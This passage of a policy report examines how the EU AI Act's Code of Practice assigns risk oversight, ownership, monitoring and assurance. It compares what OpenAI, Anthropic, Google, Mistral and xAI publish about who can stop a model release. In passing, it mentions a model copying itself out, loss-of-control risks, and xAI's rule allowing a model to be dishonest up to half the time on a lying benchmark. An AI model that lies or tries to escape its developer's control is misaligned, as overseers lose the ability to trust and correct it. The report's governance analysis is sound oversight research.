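It is harder to say how much freedom phrases such as "as suitable" and "as appropriate" give a company, and the study's methods can support different answers. Proportionality helps a company with an unusual structure that wants to do things its own way. *Effet utile* counts against appointing a chief risk officer with no staff or access to test results, because the role would have no practical effect. The chapter's rules of interpretation favour the stricter reading. They give particular weight to purpose because AI is developing quickly, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company that has no outside auditor should therefore be able to explain why it doesn't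 need one.

The study does not amend the Code. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, but it is unclear whether a study published by the Office's parent department counts as guidance. Even so, AI Office staff are unlikely to ignore the checklist when they examine a company's arrangements.

### Confirming the Framework

To see the order of the approvals, suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 September 2026 that a model it is training will be a model with systemic risk, and plans to release it on 1 December.

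The company has to confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this case the four-week deadline comes first, on 29 September. The company then has until 6 October, five business days later, to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The closest thing to a sign-off in the chapter is the term "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". These are the company's own procedures, so one company might confirm its Framework by a board committee vote and another by just an email from the chief executive. The company does have to explain in the Framework how it decides that an updated version is confirmed, so the AI Office can find out how demanding the procedure is.

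The Framework must also set out what safeguards the company would need at each level of risk and when it expects its models to reach a higher level. If governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to proceed, the company must describe how.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and marked which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53, a California law on AI safety. The November 2025 version's part on risk responsibility covers roles, resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. The developer runs light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles and before new teams inside the company get access.

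The August 2025 version includes a sample risk level for cyber offence. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing a model that capable, the developer would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. The developer would also have to check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

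METR warns that its example Framework may not fully comply with the Code, and doesn't believe it is state of the art, as the Code requires. But METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it. A Framework with a neat section on each responsibility could therefore take a lawyer only a few days to write.

A company has to reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. The assessment covers whether the company followed its own rules, including any instances where it didn't, and why. This could be the most revealing document in the process. But the company only has to notify the AI Office of the Framework and its updates, so an assessment that records broken rules could stay inside the company until the AI Office asks for it. Each update to the Framework includes a version number, a date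 and an account of what changed and why.

### Deciding that the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 covers the most important decision, which is whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels in its Framework, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one level must be beyond the model's current abilities. These levels are compulsory for four specified risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. Before deciding, the company adds a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

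If the model's systemic risks aren't acceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with them. That can mean holding the model back, restricting access or recalling it, as necessary. The company also has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. These rules also cover models the company uses only internally.

Even the model arrangement leaves unclear who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The head of product owns the risk and the chief risk officer conducts risk assessments, but neither has an explicit right to decide or to block. The board committee oversees the process but does not have to vote on each release. On a literal reading, the head of product could accept the risk of the company's newest product over the chief risk officer's objection, and the company would still have kept its commitment if it followed its own criteria.

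The company also sets its own criteria. CSET sees some protection in companies setting them in advance, because they then can't loosen them just before a launch. I would not go that far on the text alone, because a company may update its Framework. It would have to explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, which makes quiet loosening harder but still possible. It is also unclear whether the rule about confirming the Framework two weeks before release applies to later updates.

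The company records the decision in the Model Report, where it justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, lists the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describes how it decided to proceed. A sentence such as "senior leadership reviewed the evidence and approved the release" might be enough for that description, since the text requires the company to explain how it decided but not to name who decided.

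Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is partly enforcing criteria that providers wrote themselves. She says that choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing shape how safe a model is, yet providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies what to choose. Her complaint is only partly right for signatories, because the Model Report covers the reasons for proceeding and the company has to keep track of its key decisions. But a company could describe its tests at length without saying that someone chose to stop testing in a particular week, or who made that choice.

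### The Model Report

In the example, the company has to give the AI Office the Model Report by release day, 1 December. The report contains the reasons for proceeding, a description of the model, the results of all relevant tests with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside testers. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

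The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it, so a company can release the model the same day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 December. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the risk landscape. For up to three weeks after launch, the AI Office might therefore have the company's reasons for releasing the model but not most of the test results behind them.

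The employees who ran the tests and those who manage the safeguards will have to supply most of the report's content. The chapter doesn't say who signs it. As with the Framework, the company's own procedures determine who has to approve it.

The company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. If the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, which in the example means by 1 June 2027. This regular deadline probably creates more lasting work for a safety function than the launch does.

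### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, a company has to send the AI Office an initial report soon after it becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. In some cases national authorities get one too. The time limit depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out;
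- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, and the time limits allow for exceptional circumstances. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the resolution.

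If a company learned on 1 March that someone had stolen its model's weights, its initial report would be due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If the company resolved the incident on 15 April, the final report would be due by 14 June.

The risk owners, who under the model arrangement are the heads of research or product, are responsible for managing the response. The text doesn't specify whose knowledge the deadline runs from. If an engineer notices the model's role on Monday and the legal team hears about it on Thursday, the company and the AI Office could disagree about when the deadline falls.

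These limits are in calendar days, while those for the Framework and the Model Report are in business days. A company that learns on a Friday evening that its model helped shut down a power grid has until Sunday to report it. To meet that deadline, it needs someone on call who can establish what the model did and has the authority to write to a regulator without waiting for a committee. A company can assign the other responsibilities on paper without changing much in practice, but it can't meet a two-day deadline that way.

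Under the chapter's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for lawyers to agree to an early report.

### Records, and who can see them

Companies must keep incident records for at least five years. Under Commitment 10, they must also keep documentation of a model's architecture, integration into products, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give it to the AI Office on request.

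The rules are weaker for the record that would best show who had real authority, which covers the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in a company's risk management. Companies keep this record to prove they followed the chapter, but they don't have to keep it in one place and can assemble it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year retention period appears after the list of model documentation, and it is unclear whether the period also covers the record of decisions. An email thread in which the chief risk officer objected to a launch could count as part of the record, if the company still has it.

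| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Full copy within five business days of confirmation | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Framework assessment | Nothing automatically | Nothing required |
| Model Report | Full copy by release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
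| Incident reports | Initial, interim and final reports | Nothing required |
| Record of key decisions | On request | Nothing required |

Published summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards. A summary of a Model Report has to describe the risk results and safeguards in general terms. The Code doesn't specify what a summary of a Framework must include, so a company could publish one without its allocation of responsibilities. CSET criticised these limits for reducing public scrutiny. Companies can publish more than the Code requires, and an unusually detailed account of who can stop a release would be informative partly because it was voluntary.

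The AI Office sees far more than the public does, but its information also has gaps. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release. It also notes that tests are hard to compare because companies use different methods and reporting formats. The roles matter for escalation, which determines whether a tester's worrying result reaches an executive who can act on it.

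### A checklist for judging a company

The Commission's checklist is meant for providers, who know how their own company works. An outsider needs one based on evidence that a company might publish or that might come out in an investigation.

The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) are a useful start. They include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and a strong risk culture. But the ratings depend on what a company's framework includes, so a well-drafted document can score highly even if no one follows it. The table below distinguishes between naming someone to a role, giving them resources, and giving them the power to stop a release.

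| Responsibility | Name on paper | Resources | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The Framework names the board committee or independent body | Regular meetings, members who understand the risks, and test results that reach them without going through the product team | A rule that a release needs the committee's approval, or a launch that the committee delayed |
| Ownership | The Framework names an executive for each risk and the managers below | Staff and budget for safeguards, and someone on call for incidents | An executive who held back or restricted their own product because safeguards were not ready |
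| Support and monitoring | A named executive with no research or product duties | At least 20 business days for most tests, enough computing power, and access to the model with the fewest safeguards | A rule that the executive's objection blocks a launch or goes straight to the board, and a case where it did |
| Assurance | A named head of audit, or an outside auditor, who reports to the board | Auditors with technical skills, access to staff and records, and a completed audit | A critical audit finding that the company had to fix before it could proceed |

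Auditors should not have a veto, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. The best evidence of their power is a finding that the company could not ignore.

A company with nothing in the last column may still comply with the Code, and it may have such a rule but keep it private. The reason for a delayed launch needs checking before the delay counts as evidence, since companies also delay launches because of bugs, shortages of computing power or a competitor's timing.

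Each entry also needs a date, to separate roles that existed before the Code from later ones.

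## What the signatories have published about who is responsible

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all issued new safety documents in 2026 that disclose very different amounts about who is responsible for a model's most serious risks. Anthropic names the most offices, mainly in a policy it calls voluntary. OpenAI names two boards that oversee risk, but no risk owner and no head of audit. Google named three internal councils in early 2025 and now names none.

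Outsiders can judge only what companies publish, and the Code lets companies publish little. So a role that a company's public documents don't mention may still exist, and the AI Office may know who holds it.

### The comparison of November 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers' own frameworks with the Code. Its tables summarise what each framework has on the Code's measures, or note that the institute found nothing. One table covers governance, including Measures 8.1 to 8.3. Two companion tables, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), cover how companies find and reduce risks.

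The institute used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, the versions current that autumn. It also covered Meta and xAI, and found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It left out Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, so the tables cover only three of the six large developers that signed the whole Code.

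The unscored governance table lists, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike, someone to decide on releases and someone to oversee the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and the board and an independent trust oversaw them. OpenAI's leadership decided after hearing from an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversaw the leadership. Google's entry lists three councils that could review and approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability.

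The evidence in the audit row is much weaker. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute filled it mostly with audits of security controls, which check whether an outsider or a rogue employee could steal a model. Those audits are useful, but the assurance described in Measure 8.1 covers the company's whole approach to systemic risk. Google mentioned auditing only as one example of a safeguard. So in November 2025 none of the three had publicly named anyone like the Chief Audit Executive in the Code's model arrangement.

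Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their documents in the spring of 2025, before the Code came out that July, so the comparison shows how closely their policies already matched the Code, not how signing changed the companies. The match was fairly good on oversight and decisions, which supports the view that the Code's drafters borrowed from the companies.

Much of the comparison is now out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Google replaced its framework in April 2026. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a second document in May 2026. The Google column was partly out of date from the start, because the institute took the three councils' names from version 2.0 of Google's framework, which version 3.0 had already replaced.

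### OpenAI's public summary of its EU Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, ten months after it signed the Code and about nine weeks before the AI Office could fine anyone. The document legally serves as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU.

The new document applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to specific legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that the framework remained the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

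The section on who is responsible is one page long. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models with systemic risk in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The page refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

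Giving oversight to the Irish board makes legal sense. The provider has to answer the AI Office's questions, so its directors have a reason to ask whether the answers are true. The Irish board also clearly counts as a management body under the Code.

The Irish directors' powers are less clear. OpenAI doesn't explain whether they see the test results for a new model, whether they vote on its release in Europe, or what happens if they object. It commits only to showing them material changes to the framework. As directors of the provider, they could presumably refuse to put a model on the EU market, but it would be unusual for a subsidiary's board to overrule its parent company on a major launch.

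OpenAI's structure also differs from the arrangement described in Measure 8.1 because it gives oversight to a whole board instead of a committee, and a subsidiary's board is not obviously independent of the group that owns it. OpenAI may therefore have to argue that its structure is good enough.

### How OpenAI updates and checks the framework

OpenAI lists seven sources that can propose changes to the framework:

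- the Safety Advisory Group;
- the Head of Safety Systems;
- the Head of Preparedness;
- the Chief Information Security Officer;
- the Chief Compliance Officer;
- the General Counsel;
- executive leadership.

OpenAI's legal function runs the update process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. It records the changes and its reasons in a changelog and publishes them within 30 days.

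OpenAI calls this the "update and approval process" but describes no approval step. Of the roles in the public version, the lawyers' is the clearest. The boards receive changes "for oversight", which could mean that they vote on them or read about them afterwards. The full version at the AI Office should explain how OpenAI confirms an update, as the Code requires.

Lawyers are well placed to manage a document written for regulators because they know when a law or an official interpretation changes, and they are more likely than researchers to notice a missed deadline. The risk is that OpenAI maintains the framework for regulators while its real decisions follow another document. OpenAI reduces that risk by letting its safety leads propose changes, though it doesn't promise to accept them.

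OpenAI will also assess at least once every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate. For the EU Code, if OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the framework, or that it needs new measures to keep following it, it will write and carry out a remediation plan and update the framework as appropriate.

This commitment is one of the firmest in the document, and OpenAI makes it only for the EU. It could lead to changes, because managers would find a written list of failures hard to ignore and the AI Office can ask to see it. But OpenAI doesn't specify who carries out the assessment, who approves the plan, the deadline for completing it or whether either board sees it. If the lawyers who maintain the framework also judge whether the company followed it, they will partly be assessing their own work.

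The date of the first assessment is uncertain too. OpenAI counts the 12 months from the "effective dates" of the California law and the Code. The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the Code is voluntary and has no obvious effective date. The first assessment was due by August 2026 if OpenAI counts from 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began, or is due by August 2027 if it counts from the start of enforcement a year later.

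### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

The new framework adds little about the decision to release a model. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI may deploy it. The quoted wording doesn't identify who approves the model.

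The answer is in the older Preparedness Framework, which relies on the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group drawn from several parts of the company. The Future of Life Institute's tables describe how the process worked for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025:

1. OpenAI's Preparedness team gathered the results of internal and external tests in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the version called GPT-5-Thinking had reached the "High" threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release.
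3. The Preparedness team described those safeguards in a Safeguards Report, after outside testers had tried to break them.
4. The group advised on whether the safeguards were good enough.

The group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them or require a different course. So if the group recommended delaying a model and the leadership disagreed, OpenAI could launch it without breaking its own rules, unless the committee intervened.

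In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. A reasonable objection is that somebody has to weigh safety against everything else, and an advisory group with a veto would become a decision-maker with its own reasons to compromise. The Code allows executives to decide. OpenAI could address most of the concern with a smaller change, by requiring leadership to explain in writing to both boards, before launch, why it rejected the group's advice.

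Under its framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "informed by recommendations" from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". That wording would let the company leave out a recommendation that its leadership rejected. The Model Report sent to the AI Office could omit it too, and OpenAI doesn't commit to telling the Irish board when leadership overrides a recommendation.

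An override is easier when the criteria are loose. OpenAI has three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it prefers to handle by monitoring models after release, although this is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable levels. Without such levels, people the document doesn't identify must use their own judgement to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

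### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI's public documents cover oversight reasonably well and the other three responsibilities poorly.

OpenAI's framework doesn't identify an executive who owns the risks. It mentions the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems only as people who can propose changes to the framework, though either might own a risk in practice. The Safety Advisory Group can't be the owner because it only advises.

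The monitoring role is also unassigned. OpenAI's Chief Compliance Officer sounds like the right person for it because the post probably carries no research or product duties. OpenAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the risk management teams follow its framework, but the framework doesn't link those reviews to the Chief Compliance Officer or give that officer a right to object to a launch.

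For assurance, OpenAI has outside checks on security but not on risk management. It lists SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants test whether security controls worked over a period of months, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for advice on whether a model is safe enough. It names no head of internal audit and no auditor who reports to either board on how the company handles systemic risk.

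OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with steps for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents, and promises to meet legal deadlines. It doesn't identify who decides whether an event is reportable or who writes to the AI Office, even though the Code allows only two days to report the most urgent cases. OpenAI's framework also gives no figures for the staff, budget or computing power behind any of these jobs.

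OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before fines became possible. It describes how the company's frameworks fit the EU rules and again presents the new framework as building on the Preparedness Framework. It does not fill the earlier gaps, as it names no officer, committee or board.

The clearest EU additions an outsider can see in OpenAI's documents are the Irish board's oversight and the remediation plan. The rules on who decides on a release still come from a policy that OpenAI wrote before the Code existed. The AI Office may have a much fuller account, and a request for information could show whether the Irish directors have ever discussed a particular model.

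### Anthropic's offices and its trust

Anthropic also has two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic deliberately does not make it a full compliance document, and covers additional legal requirements separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025.

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's risk roles comes from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version committed the company to keeping the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, which dates from the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy is well designed and the company follows it. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether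 a model could go ahead, and the decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but says its governance commitments are similar to the earlier ones. The officer and the board therefore probably have much the same jobs, but different commitments to enforce. Anthropic used to commit to reducing risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. An officer with the same powers now has fewer fixed rules on which to base a refusal.

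The Responsible Scaling Officer's role overlaps two of the Code's four responsibilities, which the Code's model arrangement separates. The officer helps decide on releases, which is close to owning the risk, and makes sure the company follows its policy, which is monitoring. The advantage of combining these jobs is that the person who checks compliance is present when the company decides. But an employee who thinks the officer wrongly approved a model needs someone else to raise it with.

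Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and under the 2025 version these reports went to the board as well as to the officer. The company also barred non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that stop people criticising an employer, if they could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it introduced an updated reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company's transparency hub (Anthropic, 2026) also lists an alert system for urgent misuse and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

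Anthropic can cite its Long-Term Benefit Trust as oversight from outside its management. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members, including, over time, a majority of the board. The Trust is close to the "suitable independent bodies" that the Code accepts in place of a board committee.

The trust gained specific powers over risk in version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, which sets out how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trust regularly. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares it with the board and the trust.

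These reviews are the nearest thing to assurance in any of the three companies' public documents. The reviewers examine the company's reasoning about risk, and management alone can't choose them. The reviews still cover less than Measure 8.1 does, because the reviewers judge only what is in a report. An auditor of risk management would also check whether tests happened on time, testers had enough staff and managers followed the rules. Anthropic can change these arrangements at any time because its policy is voluntary.

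### Anthropic's compliance framework and the job in Dublin

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that should matter most for the EU. The company introduced it as the framework for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the Code, and said that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. The announcement covers risks, safeguards, the protection of model weights and incident response, but not who is responsible for them.

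In December 2025 Anthropic described the framework as covering cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the list on its transparency hub also included harmful manipulation, most likely because of the Code's rule on that risk. That would be an effect of European rules on what Anthropic tests for, not on who has authority.

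Anthropic is less explicit than OpenAI about its Irish company. The best clue to what Anthropic does in Ireland is a job advertisement, *AI Compliance Officer*, which was online in May 2026. Anthropic was seeking someone in Dublin, at a salary of €200,000 to €255,000, to design, build and run its compliance programme for the EU AI Act and similar laws elsewhere. The advertisement doesn't name an Irish subsidiary as the provider or mention a role for its directors, and it is unclear whether Anthropic filled the post.

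The duties fit the Code's support and monitoring role quite well. The officer would:

- keep a set of controls that match each legal duty, and have them tested on a schedule;
- review documents that go to regulators;
- prepare the company for audits and inspections;
- report on material risks to leadership and the board;
- directly run some "second-line" controls, the kind of checks that a bank's separate risk department carries out.

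The officer would report to the Head of Integrity & Compliance and work with the Responsible Scaling team without managing it. Anthropic expected the officer to build a small team. The role has authority over the compliance programme, but nothing in the advertisement allows the officer to delay a model's release.

The advertisement also shows that Anthropic still needed "a dedicated owner" for the programme nine months after it signed the Code. Lawyers and policy staff may have been doing the work in the meantime, and job advertisements tend to make a role sound newer and larger than it is. Even so, a paid post mainly about compliance with AI laws is better evidence of added capacity than a paragraph in a framework.

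### Google's missing councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026 and still listed it as the latest version at the end of July. The changelog for this version lists a description of Google's internal governance structure, which is three sentences long. In it, Google says that it has a comprehensive structure, that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate problems.

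The quoted words are very close to the text of Measure 8.1. In them, Google in effect repeats the requirement and declares that it meets it, without saying who has which job.

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve Google's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google applied the framework. Version 3.1 assigns the same decisions to "the appropriate governance function" and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

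The councils may still exist and do the same work. Large companies reorganise often, and Google's lawyers may not want to publish a new framework each time a committee changes its name. They may also have worried that naming a council would create a promise that a regulator or litigant could quote. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't check whether a council met unless Google names it.

Despite the vague language, Google's rule is fairly firm. If a model reaches one of Google's capability levels, Google releases it outside the company only after the governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. For the highest levels, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, the function also reviews a safety case, a written argument that Google has reduced severe risks enough. Some high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, need the same approval. This is a sign-off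 in the full sense, a recorded judgement without which a release can't go ahead, but Google doesn't name the person or committee that gives it.

The anonymous approver also has wide discretion. Google may consider what other companies' models can already do and how weak their safeguards are, on the theory that another capable model would then add little risk. It may also accept weaker security for model weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks. These considerations may be sensible, but they make it more important to know who weighs them and whether that person also wants the model launched.

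Google has no stated arrangement for assurance. Its framework includes a yearly review of whether Google has followed its own rules, and the unnamed governance bodies look at the result. Google's parent company, Alphabet, must have a board audit committee because it is listed on an American stock exchange. That committee is an obvious place to assign assurance, but Google doesn't connect the two. Google also doesn't identify which Google company is the provider in the EU.

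The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found the same gap. It recommended that Google establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and undergo an independent audit. It also said it was unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executive leadership.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Microsoft and Amazon each published a framework for their most capable models in February 2025, five months before the Code was published. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. The company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework. At Amazon, if a test result exceeds a danger threshold, staff report it to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security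 officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards before release.

Before they signed, both companies therefore had an identifiable process for getting a decision from executives. Amazon's process includes the executive whose team built the model, similar to the risk owner in the Code's example arrangement. But documents from February 2025 can't show how either company has since allocated the Code's four responsibilities. The Future of Life Institute left both companies out of its 2025 tables and its 2026 index, so outsiders have compared them with other companies less than their size warrants.

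Mistral has the weakest public record of the six full signatories. In the 2026 index it came last of nine companies, with failing grades for its safety framework and for governance. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and a governance structure, and said that the company's leadership consistently played down the most serious risks.

Mistral may not be breaking the Code, because it could have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. Its low grade may also partly reflect that it didn't answer the institute's survey. But an outsider can't find the name of anyone responsible for systemic risk at Mistral.

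### What the 2026 grades add

The index is the successor to the November 2025 tables, though it is a different exercise. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged their grades. Two areas bear on risk roles:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
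|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The ranking agrees with what the companies have published about their offices. So does the institute's general finding that companies issued fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The evidence included Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's new framework, which was published six days before the cutoff, but not Anthropic's July version, which came later.

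The grades are a poor measure of whether signing the Code improved anything, because signing is itself one of the 37 indicators. Two others are answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company can therefore gain credit for cooperating, which is fair to reward but is little evidence of who can stop a release. Meta refused to sign but came fourth, above both Mistral and xAI, which also weakens the case for any simple link between signing and governance.

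### Company by company

In the table below, "named" means a company has publicly identified an office or body that does the job. "Vague" means it describes the job without making clear who does it, or mentions a suitable office without giving it the job. "Absent" means its public framework contains nothing that matches the job. Anthropic's entries for ownership and monitoring rely partly on its 2025 policy. Microsoft and Amazon are not rated, because a fair rating would require a framework written after the Code.

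| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named: board of OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU; Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Vague: "leadership" decides on releases, with no owner for each risk | Vague: the Safety Advisory Group advises, and the Chief Compliance Officer has no stated monitoring role | Absent: outside auditors check security only |
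| Anthropic | Named: board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Named: Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Vague: the Responsible Scaling Officer also does this, and Anthropic has advertised for an AI Compliance Officer | Vague: outside reviewers examine Risk Reports, and the trust approves the choice of reviewers |
| Google | Vague: "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Vague: responsibilities "allocated across all levels" | Vague: legal, compliance and safety reviews | Absent |
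| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Mistral | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

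## xAI and Meta: internal arrangements without a full signature

xAI signed the chapter of the Code that requires companies to allocate the four risk responsibilities, while Meta signed nothing. Yet Meta has named the office that approves a release in its public documents, and xAI has named nobody. If signing either reflected or built compliance capacity, xAI should resemble the full signatories on safety governance and Meta should look weaker, but these documents suggest nearly the opposite.

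### xAI's framework of August 2025

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, three weeks after announcing that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. The framework was late, because xAI (2025) had promised in a February draft to release a new version within three months.

The framework covers malicious use, such as help with building weapons, and loss of control. xAI addresses responsibility in one sentence, saying it integrates "the approach of designating risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks it has identified. A risk owner is normally a particular person who answers for a particular risk, so this is close to the Code's ownership role. But xAI didn't disclose who the owners were, how senior they were or which risks they had, and its wording leaves unclear whether it had appointed any.

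xAI was more specific about when it would release a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed.

Even these limits were not firm. xAI said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release, and that the expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. It gave the reasonable example of a model that could help hackers but might still be worth giving to trusted defenders. But xAI didn't restrict the exception to cases like that, or name the person who would weigh the benefits against the risks.

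In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework, no body to support and monitor risk management, and no internal or external audit. Three of the four responsibilities were missing from xAI's public document less than four months after the company signed. The Commission had told signatories that they could take time to implement the Code, so this was not necessarily a breach.

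AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written within weeks of the framework's publication, argued that the framework reduced risk very little and that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The criticism of the MASK limit is fair, because a model could lie less than half the time on the benchmark and still try to escape its developer's control.

### What xAI changed after signing

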